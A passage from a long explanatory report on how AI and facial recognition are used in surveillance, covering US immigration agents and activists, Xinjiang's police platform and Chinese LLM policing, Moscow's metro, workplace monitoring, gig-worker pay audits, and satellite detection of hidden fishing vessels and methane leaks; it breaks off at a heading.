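The activists argue that people can't hold an officer responsible without knowing who the officer is. Manríquez, who sympathizes with them, describes families who watched agents in unmarked cars take their neighbors and could not say who had done it. Masks also make it easier for criminals to pose as agents.

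Cheap face search strengthens the arguments both for and against letting immigration officers cover their faces. It helps the public identify an abusive officer, but it also lets anyone with a video find the name of an officer whose face is uncovered, and a name often leads to an address. A visible badge number would be a reasonable compromise because a court or an inspector, but not a stranger, could use it to identify the officer. This would depend on an inspector being willing to investigate.

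DHS objects when people publish an officer's name, but it has not given observers the same protection. Its agents recited Emily's address to her through a car window.

### Subpoenas, blocked links and takedowns

DHS has tried to unmask some of its critics by sending technology companies administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval. In 2025, Sherman Austin, who runs an Instagram account about ICE activity, shared a post that named an agent using public information, including a name tag. Days later, Meta told him the government wanted his account data. The subpoena's stated reason was "Officer Safety/Doxing". Austin and an anonymous user who had collaborated on the post went to court, and DHS withdrew both subpoenas. A lawyer for the ACLU of Pennsylvania told NPR that DHS had withdrawn its subpoena in every challenge he knew of. The department may be trying to avoid a ruling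 that would stop the practice. Avoiding one would leave it free to keep using these subpoenas against people who can't find a lawyer within ten days.

Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security secretary, warned repeatedly that officials would treat sharing officers' information as a crime. In June 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill to criminalize publishing a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. Such a law would be hard to enforce against Skinner, who is in the Netherlands. It would also face a First Amendment challenge, especially from people who republish names that are already public.

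Technology companies have done more than the courts to limit the activists' reach. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of ICE agents, after the Justice Department demanded it. In January 2026, Meta blocked links to ICE List on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. After the October leak, the DHS contractor ZeroFox sent takedown demands, and Bluesky blocked links to the searchable archive, as Starks reported in *Leaked DHS employee archive, Icepick, faces challenges to stay online* (2026). Bluesky has not said whether the government asked it to block the links.

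These measures made the names harder to find but did not remove them. The company that managed the archive's web address suspended the address, but the archive's Icelandic host refused to delete the data, and by the end of October the site was back at a new address. People could also download a copy to run on a laptop. Someone wrongly included in the archive would have no more success getting the data deleted.

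### The state mask laws

California passed two laws to make federal agents identifiable. The No Secret Police Act banned most masks, and the No Vigilantes Act required visible identification. The Justice Department sued in November 2025, arguing that the mask ban discriminated against federal officers by exempting state ones, and that a state has no authority to regulate federal officers in any case. UNC School of Government's *Federal Court Enjoins California’s Law* notes that lawmakers in at least 17 states had proposed mask bans by then, but only California had passed one.

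In February 2026, Snyder blocked the mask ban because it exempted state officers, but left the identification requirement in place, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge blocks California’s ban on federal agents wearing face masks*. California could have removed the exemption by extending the ban to its own officers, but it had no similar fix for the argument about state authority, which soon became the greater obstacle.

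A federal appeals court suspended the identification requirement in April. In October it ruled that California cannot use the law to make federal agents wear identification (Bilyk, *CA can’t prosecute ICE agents who don’t wear visible badges*, 2026). In November, Snyder permanently barred the state from enforcing either law against federal agents (Velie, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*, 2026).

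In August a federal judge also blocked New York's mask ban and identification rule, finding that they probably violated the Constitution's supremacy clause, which puts federal law above state law (Associated Press' *N.Y. can’t ban federal agents from wearing face coverings, judge rules* (2026)).

The rulings leave the decision with the federal government, and for now immigration agents can cover their faces while scanning other people's. Congress could require agents to show their faces, but UNC said in February that a bill to do so was unlikely to pass.

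### What a name is worth

The government's advantage in records is probably permanent. Its gallery contains hundreds of millions of good photos, which people had to provide to get a passport or a driver's license. It can also buy data, and CBP has signed a contract with Clearview AI, which has collected billions of face pictures from the internet. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE is also linking its enforcement systems through a shared layer of data and AI. Agents can wear masks and delete their social media accounts to stay out of the activists' gallery. Observers can cover their faces too, but they can't easily take the license plates off their cars.

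The activists' one advantage is that a few insiders can give them thousands of names at once. Icepick also included lists of internal working groups, some connected with Mobile Fortify and undercover operations. Within days, the magazine Reason had used the lists to report on ICE staff embedded with US military commands. That reporting exposed the institution rather than one officer, using information that no face search of a masked agent could have revealed.

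Acting on a name is much harder for activists than for immigration agents. Agents can detain someone on the street after a scan, or put the person's data where a border officer will see it. ICE List can publish a name and has sent photos and video to New York's attorney general, but a prosecutor would need better evidence than a reconstructed face to charge an agent. California lawmakers have proposed making it easier to sue federal agents over civil rights violations, according to KQED's *California’s ban on masked immigration agents struck down by federal appeals court*. Such a law would make a correct name much more useful, because anyone who sues an agent eventually has to establish the agent's identity.

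## State surveillance in China and other authoritarian countries

Americans whom immigration agents scan can go to court, and some have, but people in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China, cannot. Police there have used cameras, phone data and a computer system to choose people for detention, and no judge appears to review the choice. By credible estimates, up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were in "political education" camps by 2019. Outsiders know a good deal about how officials chose them because insiders leaked files and Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the police's phone app.

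### How Xinjiang's police platform works

The app connects officers to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which the state-owned military contractor CETC built. Human Rights Watch enlisted Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The investigators could see from the code what officers have to enter and do. They had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could only partly infer how the central system works.

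Machines provide much of the data. Cameras, some with facial recognition, film people in public. "Wifi sniffers" pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and laptops, while checkpoints and gated housing compounds log who passes through. The platform also draws on electricity use and package deliveries. People supply a lot of the information too. From 2014, Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, and a later campaign required officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. The officials record details such as a person's height, blood type, car and religious status, and the system links all of it to the person's national ID number. ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the Implant Files, also mentions networks of informants.

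The analysis seems much cruder than the data collection. Much of it appears to consist of simple rules that trigger an investigation when someone drives a car or carries a phone registered to another person, uses more electricity than normal, or stays abroad "for too long". Officers also check phones for 51 tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship. Human Rights Watch could not tell how much the central system uses more advanced methods.

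When a rule flags someone, the system sends an officer a "mission" with the person's details and the reason for suspicion. The officer questions the person or their relatives, sometimes searches the phone, fills in a form, and says whether the person needs further investigation. The app records the officer's location each time and scores officials on how well they complete their tasks.

A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T went through all of these steps. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked spreadsheet of over 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which gives the reason for her detention as "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the spreadsheet gives their length to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number, and Ms. T's sister answered. The sister had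 heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only on weekends.

### One week's list

A secret bulletin that ICIJ obtained shows that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The Irish Times' *China Cables* describes more fully what officials did with them.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
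| Sent to camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Formally arrested | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Officials could not yet act | 5,508 | 23% |
| Others | 419 | 2% |

Police detained two thirds of the people on the list within days. Under the instructions in the leaked documents, officials were to detain people in almost every case unless they could rule out suspicion, so the share detained is very weak evidence that the list identified dangerous people.

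The Aksu spreadsheet shows that officials detained people for little reason. They gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, and did not accuse any of those people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative or someone else they knew. Others were listed for repeatedly switching off their phones or for being "born after the 1980s", and one man for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s.

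Because plotters are rare, most people on such a list would be innocent, which is known as the base-rate problem. That would make the list useless to a government that wanted to find only plotters, but one that wanted to frighten and re-educate a whole population could use every name on it.

China's government told the Guardian that the documents were "pure fabrication", but experts who examined them judged them authentic. The government also said that the camps are training centers that have prevented terrorism, and pointed out that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. Xinjiang had seen violence before then, including riots in 2009 that killed nearly 200 people. But locking up a large part of a population might well prevent attacks even if the computer picked people at random, so the lull is poor evidence that the platform can find terrorists.

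Officials have since found other uses for the data, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and welfare programs. In January 2020, a procurement document showed CETC building a similar platform in Yinchuan, in the Ningxia region, for nearly $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority.

### LLMs in police stations, courts and prisons

The Xinjiang platform was in full operation by 2017, so it was built without LLMs. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) covers what Chinese officials have added since. The researchers work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and relied heavily on procurement notices, state media and companies' own advertising. These sources are good evidence of what officials want and what companies promise, but they provide little evidence of how well any of it works.

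Many Chinese cities have a "city brain", a control center that combines data from cameras and other sensors. The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. Chinese police have long been able to recognize a face in the street. Getting the information to the right officer in time is harder, and officials hope newer AI will help with this. Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese LLM, to its city brain in February 2025. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, say their DeepSeek system can analyze suspects' movements and help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues judge that such uses are still at an early stage.

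LLM use is more advanced in prosecutors' offices. Shanghai prosecutors began training models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023. The resulting system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. Anhui province says its system cuts the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50% to 70%. At that rate, a prosecutor who did nothing but review cases could handle two to three times as many.

AI could improve the work of China's courts as well as speed it up. The courts have long backlogs and too few trained lawyers, and consistent sentencing recommendations could protect some defendants from a harsh judge. But defense lawyers get almost none of the benefit. Shanghai's older case-management system uses over 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, to make recommendations on arrest and bail. Two academics with inside access found that prosecutors told defendants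 what the system recommended but not what data or model it used. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. In Wisconsin, AI was able to help a defense lawyer get a case dismissed because she had a right to the police's recordings and a judge willing to rule against the police. Chinese defense lawyers usually lack both that right and such a judge.

Prisons use AI to monitor people who have already lost most of their privacy. Fujian's prison administration says it is using DeepSeek to combine inmates' communications, family background and risk assessments into profiles that predict their behavior. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, facial recognition at roll call flagged inmates who looked angry, and a psychologist intervened. Looking angry in prison is weak evidence of anything, and inmates have nobody outside to complain to.

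### Monitoring Uyghur and Tibetan

Speaking a minority language used to give people some protection from surveillance. DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, because companies have little to gain from serving so few people. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion.

The state is funding work to close this gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. According to its website, the laboratory aims to build a "prevention and control platform" that collects posts, pictures and videos, detects topics and feelings, and issues early warnings. The platform is meant to cover China's minority regions and countries along the Belt and Road, China's network of overseas infrastructure projects. More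 than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and many of them may have thought the Chinese state could not monitor them there.

This is close to what Schneier called mass spying. The same models could also translate a medical leaflet or help a Tibetan speaker use a government website, and officials usually present them as tools for such purposes. Ryan and colleagues found plans, grants and some testing, but no evidence of how accurately the models process Uyghur jokes or Tibetan poems.

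### Censors at $420 a month

Automated censorship is much more mature. Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so they all need censors. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of the largest, built AI systems for their own platforms and now sell them to smaller firms. Baidu's models screen text, pictures, audio and live video, block violations they detect with high confidence, and queue doubtful cases for human review.

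Human reviewers are needed because the software is bad at handling satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Communist Party considers sensitive. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers asked for "political acumen", and some wanted people who could read Uyghur or Tibetan. Most of the jobs paid between $420 and $840 a month. Employers also expect reviewers to report the software's mistakes, which engineers use to improve it, so the reviewers are helping to automate their own work.

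AI review saves less money where wages are low. At 40 hours a week, these reviewers earn about $2.40 to $4.90 an hour. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at 10 cents for an hour of video, would be about 25 to 50 times cheaper. That cost advantage is a tenth or less of its advantage over an American agent. China could already afford a great deal of human censorship. Speed may matter more to the censors than cost, because a post that software deletes within seconds has no time to spread.

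### AI-tocracy

None of this proves that AI keeps a government in power. The most ambitious attempt to find out is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the companies that sell the technology become more innovative.

"AI-tocracy" draws on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. It also matches 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial recognition companies, which yields 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. One purchase was for a system in Heilongjiang province that had to cover at least 30 million people.

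Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021), in a draft of *AI-tocracy*, wrote their first test as:

*AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β × Unrestᵢ,ₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢ,ₜ*

Here *i* is a prefecture (an administrative area usually centered on a city) and *t* is a quarter of a year. *AI* is the amount of facial recognition that local security agencies buy per resident in the following quarter. *γᵢ* accounts for anything permanent about a prefecture, such as being rich, and *αₜ* accounts for anything that affects all of China at once, such as falling prices. With both accounted for, *β* measures whether a prefecture buys more than usual after more unrest than usual, and it was positive.

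Purchases rose only slightly before an episode and much more in the quarter after it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Forces that had bought more facial recognition technology later hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits went into skilled desk jobs.

A factory closing, for example, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used the weather to separate out the effect of unrest. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, local rain or wind affects whether people in other places protest too, but it shouldn't affect what the police there buy three months later except through the protest. Unrest that the weather predicted also led to more purchases.

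The second test is more indirect. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it could make the technology look as if it caused protests. The researchers therefore asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest has less effect where police already own more of the technology. As a hypothetical example, if good weather added ten protests in a group of prefectures with little facial recognition but only six in a similar group with a lot of it, the researchers would infer that the technology had prevented four. They did find that the weather had a smaller effect where police had more facial recognition. Facial recognition that banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no such difference.

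In the third test, firms produced about ten more software products each, an increase of 48.6%, within two years of their first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest. Some of these products were for commercial customers. The firms were also three times as likely to start exporting, and competitors without contracts did not seem to suffer. If all three results hold, spending on repression funds better technology, which in turn makes repression easier.

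### Does facial recognition really prevent protests?

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is strong. The purchases come after the unrest, the weather test supports this explanation, and we would expect police to buy equipment after a protest.

The evidence that the purchases prevent unrest is weaker. Dizikes (2023), in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, reports that the researchers acknowledge they "cannot directly estimate the effect". A police force that buys facial recognition after a riot may also recruit informants, threaten organizers and install more cameras. The comparison with banks and hospitals rules out the possibility that any modern, well-funded prefecture would have fewer protests, but it doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of other measures police take at the same time.

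The measure of unrest is another problem. On average, only about a quarter of the events were protests, and nearly half were threats, such as a threat to start a boycott. All of the events came from news reports, so if tighter control also makes reporters and witnesses more cautious, recorded unrest would fall faster than real unrest. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that counts from other sources, including Radio Free Asia, look similar. This supports the overall count, but it is weaker evidence that reporting in a prefecture stays the same after its police buy new technology.

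Even so, the study offers an indirect way to measure what nobody can count directly. It uses the weather to estimate how much unrest to expect, then compares the shortfall between places. This method can't show whether people stayed home out of fear of the cameras or because police had already arrested the organizers.

The data also stop before ChatGPT and cover facial recognition, which identifies people but doesn't analyze what they say. An LLM that reads messages might help police stop a protest before anyone appears on a street camera, or it might produce so many false alarms that police ignore it. Beraja and his co-authors' next project, on China's exports of facial recognition, leaves this question open. They also warn against reading too much into their results, since they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

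### Moscow's metro and Hong Kong's streets

Sania and colleagues describe how Sfera, a facial recognition system that the authorities introduced in the Moscow metro as a modern way to pay fares, became a tool for the police. It can draw on passport and other government databases, and its developers trained it partly on data from an app for doxxing people.

By 2022, police had detained 141 people for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest was planned. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempted the police and security services from its limits.

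The metro suits this kind of search. Police looking for known protesters need only a short list of faces, which keeps false matches down, and they know which station the person is in. Many Muscovites can't easily avoid the metro. But the figure of 141 counts only known detentions, and nobody has published how many protesters the system missed or how many passengers it mistook for someone else. Even a small number of detentions may deter others from protesting, if everyone who has protested has to worry that the camera at the ticket barrier will recognize them.

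In a more recent case, Ryan and colleagues report that Hong Kong's government is installing tens of thousands of facial recognition cameras, extending the mainland's style of surveillance to the city. The purchase fits the pattern in *AI-tocracy*, since Hong Kong had enormous protests in 2019. The protesters often used masks and umbrellas to hide from cameras, which is harder to do on an ordinary trip to work.

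### What rulers don't know

Rulers who watch everyone can still be badly informed, because they learn about their country largely from officials who want to look competent and citizens who are afraid to complain.

In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen studied a Chinese monitoring agency's internal reports to senior officials about complaints people had posted online. The agency tended to leave out accusations of corruption against lower officials and people connected to them. The senior officials could in principle have read these public complaints themselves, but they relied on others to do it. An LLM could help rulers a great deal here, because a minister could have it summarize every complaint in a province without asking the province's officials.

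Software that bypasses officials may not last long if those officials decide whether to use it. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that some local governments had stopped using Zero Trust, an AI system that searched government databases for signs of corruption. It is plausible that officials didn't want to be investigated, though one newspaper report isn't enough to establish this. Police unions in the United States have opposed AI review of body camera footage more openly.

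AI also doesn't help much when the underlying records are false. An official who worked with the Xinjiang platform told Human Rights Watch that at first they arrested people for sharing terrorist videos or taking part in riots. Later each area had a quota for arrests, so they detained drunkards, lazy people and people who quarreled with neighbors, and accused them of being extremists. A model trained on those records will learn to classify drunkards as extremists, and a better model will do so more consistently.

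The officials also invented reassuring answers. When the platform lost track of someone, they went to his home and suggested that he had been working in the fields all week. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. This protected many villagers, but it also meant that some of the data in the country's most intrusive surveillance system was made up.

Citizens' own words are an even less reliable source. People who know that software reads their messages will praise the government or talk about something else. Phone locations and electricity use are harder to fake, but they don't show whether someone is loyal. Chinese rules also require recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy", which usually means praise for party policies. When a government promotes praise and deletes criticism, its measurements of public opinion online largely reflect its own promotion and censorship.

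Protests can be useful to rulers for the same reason. Beraja and colleagues mention the argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government find out what local officials are hiding. Those officials can't easily hide a crowd outside a town hall. If facial recognition prevents the crowd from forming, they are safer, and Beijing may learn much later about grievances such as stolen land or unpaid wages. AI therefore probably helps rulers learn where people are and whom they know, but makes it harder to find out what they think.

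### Officials who refuse

Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out repression, and those people sometimes refuse. In October 1989, East German security forces did not fire on a huge demonstration in Leipzig, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. Refusal is usually less dramatic, as when a clerk loses a file or a policeman knocks on a door and accepts the first excuse.

The Xinjiang official described this kind of refusal. Officials had more checks to make than they could do properly, and after the first period they rarely marked anyone as suspicious. The official wasn't sure if the cause was "our conscience or that we are tired". Everyone wanted to leave. Fear limited this refusal, because the campaign also targeted officials seen as disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were in the most danger.

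AI can make it harder for officials to refuse quietly, even when they still make the final decision. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who doesn't want to charge someone the model recommends prosecuting, or who prefers probation to the prison term it suggests, has to explain why and send a form to a superior for approval. This rule might catch a prosecutor who takes bribes, but it also makes leniency take more time and attract more attention than agreeing with the model. Police in Xinjiang had even less discretion. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it anyway.

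Automation can also remove the people who might refuse. Suppose an unjust case passes through ten officials, each with a 5% chance of quietly stopping it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%*

If software does the work of seven of them, the chance falls to 14%. The real numbers are unknown, and officials who fear the same boss don't decide independently. But the calculation shows why small acts of refusal, each unlikely, can matter much more in a large bureaucracy than in a small one.

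So far, AI has replaced more of the people who watch than of the people who use force. Chinese police forces with more facial recognition hired fewer officers, and software now does much of the censors' work. But the camps in Xinjiang needed many guards and other staff. The leaked manual calls for guard posts, patrols, and staff to accompany inmates whenever they leave the camp for medical treatment. LLMs can't do this work, so a government that wants to imprison a million people still has to find guards.

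Minor punishments need far fewer people. A 2023 procurement document for Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, describes cameras and drones that would detect illegal parking and street vendors and "intelligently enforce the law" without an officer present. It's unclear how much of this exists. Fines, travel bans and blocked accounts could all be imposed without police meeting the person, and they would be enough to make a critic's life very difficult.

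A ruler can more easily choose a smaller staff for loyalty and pay them well. But each remaining insider may also have access to far more information. A clerk with a paper file could once have exposed what happened to a few families, while the Aksu list, leaked as a single spreadsheet, named more than 2,000 people.

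## Firms as watchers and as the watched

A company can monitor its staff more closely than most governments monitor citizens, and it can fire them over what it finds, though it can't detain anyone. It owns the laptops, the phone system and the door locks, so it can easily get records. Outsiders who want to know whether a company underpays its workers, fishes illegally or leaks gas have to find other evidence.

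### What employers collect

Workers call monitoring software "bossware". *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (De Los Santos, Do and colleagues, 2024) lists location trackers, screen recorders, mouse trackers, keystroke recorders and programs that switch on a webcam. Employers also log badge swipes, which can show whether staff come in as often as a hybrid work policy requires. Most of these tools produce counts, such as keystrokes or idle minutes, and turn them into a score or an alert for a manager.

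Activity counts are a poor measure of most office work because they miss the hour a programmer spends thinking and include fake activity from a gadget that jiggles the mouse. LLMs let employers examine the work itself by summarizing calls, flagging hostile emails or describing what is on a screen. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could review a year of one employee's screen recordings, about 2,000 hours, for $200. A call center that used to check a few of each agent's calls can now score all of them.

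Software that manages people is already common. In a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, about 90% of American firms used at least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. These tools include simple scheduling programs, so intrusive monitoring must be rarer.

Employers have good reasons for some monitoring. Financial regulators make banks keep traders' messages, a hospital needs to know who opened a patient's file, and a camera in a truck can trigger an alarm when the driver nods off. An employee who copies the customer database before quitting can harm thousands of people. But each of these purposes requires only a narrow set of records. For example, an employer could detect the copying of the database from a log of file downloads, without using webcams.

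Workers object that employers often monitor them secretly and keep the data to themselves. When a client uses that data to accuse a freelancer of slacking, the freelancer may have no independent record to dispute it. Some contracts also forbid software that blocks tracking. De Los Santos and colleagues cite research linking this kind of surveillance to chronic stress, depression and anxiety, although stressful workplaces may also monitor their workers more.

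The evidence that monitoring makes people work better is weak. A meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues (2023), covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitoring increases stress, whatever form it takes. Workers minded monitoring less when employers were open about it and collected less data.

Monitoring can still work well against a specific kind of misconduct. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior, not because thieves left. Voiding a bill that a customer has already paid is fairly clear evidence of theft, while a pause in typing can have many causes. Both studies cover software older than today's LLMs, which might judge work more fairly than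 a keystroke counter or might just be more intrusive. There is less evidence on whether monitoring makes people quit.

Regulators can ask employers to document how their monitoring works. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accountability Capture* that this has mixed effects. If a company has to record which metrics and thresholds its software uses, staff have something to investigate and challenge. But to show that the system treats staff properly, the company may also have to log more of what they do. The researchers surveyed 100 professionals and found that some employees resist such record-keeping. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to evaluate workers. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties until December 2027.

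### How workers recover a hidden pay rule

Gig workers, who take jobs one at a time through an app, know what each job paid but often not why. Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, used to have a simple rule:

*pay = $5 + 7.5% of the order*

Shipt used to pay workers a fixed $5 plus 7.5% of the order, a formula they could work out from two receipts. If a $40 order paid $8 and a $100 order paid $12.50, the extra $60 added $4.50, or 7.5%, and the remaining $5 was the fixed part. In 2020 Shipt moved to a formula that it said reflected effort, but did not publish it. A worker whose pay then fell couldn't tell whether the new formula paid less or that week's orders were smaller.

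Pooling receipts helps because it allows people to compare similar orders. With enough of them, a researcher can hold the order's size and the city constant and see what else changes the pay. Averages also become more precise:

*uncertainty of an average = s / √n*

If pay for similar orders typically varies by $3, average pay calculated from nine receipts has an uncertainty of $1, too much to detect a 50-cent cut. Pooling 900 receipts reduces the uncertainty to 10 cents. Pooling receipts is also the only way to discover that an app offers two people different pay for the same job, because neither sees the other's offer.

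The nonprofit Coworker.org built a calculator, mentioned by De Los Santos and colleagues, to measure how Shipt's new pay formula affected its workers. Workers texted in screenshots of their pay, software extracted the numbers, and Calacci, a researcher then at MIT, analyzed them. More than 200 workers took part. About 40% of them were earning less under the new formula, while others earned more, so Shipt's statements about average pay could be true even though many workers had taken a cut. The project could measure the change without recovering the whole formula. But the participants were volunteers, and people who suspect a pay cut have more reason to volunteer, so the 40% figure may overstate the share among all Shipt workers.

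In a larger project, Hara and colleagues (2018) used a browser extension to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where clients pay for small online jobs. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Such a figure includes time spent looking for tasks and doing work that clients reject, which the price of a task does not show.

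Drivers for Uber and Lyft have compared what riders pay with what drivers receive, and Mechanical Turk workers share reviews of clients. Informal monitoring is even more widespread. Everyone De Los Santos and colleagues interviewed had already monitored a client or a platform in some way, and gig workers commonly save chats, take screenshots or run a dashboard camera. Monitoring sometimes improved trust, because workers who kept track of what clients wanted served them better.

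These tools are hard to scale. Gig workers rarely meet, do different kinds of jobs, and have to collect the data in unpaid time. They also worry about breaking the platform's rules and losing their accounts. Platforms can cut off the data, too. In 2021, DoorDash demanded that the app Para stop showing delivery drivers tips that DoorDash hid until the job was done. LLMs make reading thousands of screenshots almost free, but other parts of the work were always harder. Someone still has to recruit the workers, and a company that changes its formula every few months can make last year's receipts useless.

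### Ships that broadcast no position

Outside monitors can see a company's ships without its cooperation. Many large vessels carry AIS, a radio system that broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit, collects these signals and puts them on a public map. But a captain can switch AIS off, and some ships never use it.

Radar satellites can find those ships. They send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The sea scatters most of each pulse away, while a metal hull bounces much of it back and appears as a bright dot. A neural network then classifies each dot as a fishing vessel or not.

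The last step is to match the dots with AIS signals. A ship may have sent its last signal half an hour before the picture was taken, and at 10 knots it would have moved about 9 kilometers since. The software therefore has to estimate where each broadcasting ship was when the picture was taken. A dot with no plausible match is a ship that was not publicly tracked.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), by researchers at Global Fishing Watch and elsewhere, applied this to images from 2017 to 2021. It detected vessels 23.1 million times, which works out to about 63,300 vessels at any moment, nearly half of them fishing. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels.

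Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden* acknowledges that not all boats have to broadcast, so an untracked ship isn't necessarily breaking the law. The finding mainly shows that anyone who relied on the public map missed most industrial fishing. It also showed coast guards where to look, since the researchers found many untracked vessels inside marine protected areas.

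Later work has been more encouraging. *'The ocean is no longer too big to watch'* reports that 78.5% of 1,380 protected areas in one study showed no commercial fishing. The strictest protected areas do best, while industrial vessels still appear in many others. But radar can miss violations. GIJN notes that it detects small boats poorly and covers the sea less often than AIS does, so it doesn't record a boat that enters and leaves between two satellite passes.

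Global Fishing Watch (2026) announced in September that it would work with Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory, to bring AI agents to ocean monitoring. The agents could help analysts pick out suspicious vessels faster, but they can't send patrol boats to investigate them.

### The fleets have AI too

Fishing companies can use the same kind of data to catch more fish. In a report on Chinese AI, Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese fleets fishing far from home are adopting AI platforms that help them locate their catch. Such software can combine satellite readings of sea temperature and plankton with a company's own records of past catches. Ryan and colleagues think this puts local fishers, who often work from small boats, at a further disadvantage.

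The satellite readings are often free to everyone, including a fishing village in West Africa, but the catch records are not. A fleet with hundreds of ships gets new data from every haul. It also tests the model's predictions by fishing, so it wastes some fuel when they are wrong and can act immediately when they are right. A coastal government that spots an untracked trawler, by contrast, has to find a patrol boat, catch the crew in the act and win a case.

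The fleets' use of AI can still be legitimate. A ship that finds fish faster burns less fuel, and a government could require the same platforms to report catches. Without enforceable limits, though, better prediction mostly helps the best-equipped boats reach the fish first.

### How satellites find methane

Methane is an invisible gas that, over 20 years, warms the planet far more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. A few large leaks cause much of the oil and gas industry's emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) looks for these leaks with a system called MARS and alerts governments and companies.

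Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared sunlight. Satellites such as Sentinel-2 measure one infrared band that methane absorbs strongly and another that it barely affects. An older method compares the two at each point on the ground:

*signal = (c × B₁₂ − B₁₁) / B₁₁*

*B₁₂* is the brightness in the band that methane absorbs, and *B₁₁* is the brightness in the other band. The constant *c* scales them so that the signal is near zero over ordinary ground, and a plume pushes it below zero. Some rocks and roofs also push it below zero, so analysts subtract the signal measured in an earlier, cloudless picture of the same place. This cancels out the rocks and roofs and leaves any new plume.

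Many false alarms remain, because crops, moisture and shadows also change between pictures. In *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*, Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe the model that UNEP now uses. They trained it on images that experts had labeled by hand, which took up to five minutes per image. The model takes in both pictures, the difference between them, a cloud map and wind data. The wind data helps because a real plume should stretch downwind.

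The test used 43,529 images from 2024, of which 1,813 contained plumes. The counts below are calculated from the reported detection and error rates.

| Method | Plumes found | False alarms | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older formula | about 1,430 | about 28,800 | 5% |
| Earlier machine learning model | about 850 | about 4,200 | 17% |
| UNEP's model | about 1,430 | about 3,300 | 30% |
| UNEP's model, strict setting | about 1,050 | about 400 | 72% |

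Only one image in 24 contained a plume, so on the normal setting most of the model's flags are still wrong. UNEP accepts this because people review every detection before UNEP sends an alert. The model lets a team of five do work that would otherwise need dozens of people. It did about as well at 697 sites that were not in its training data.

It misses many smaller leaks. In experiments where researchers released methane at known rates, it found every leak above 3 tonnes an hour but only five of 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes.

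### Thirteen percent

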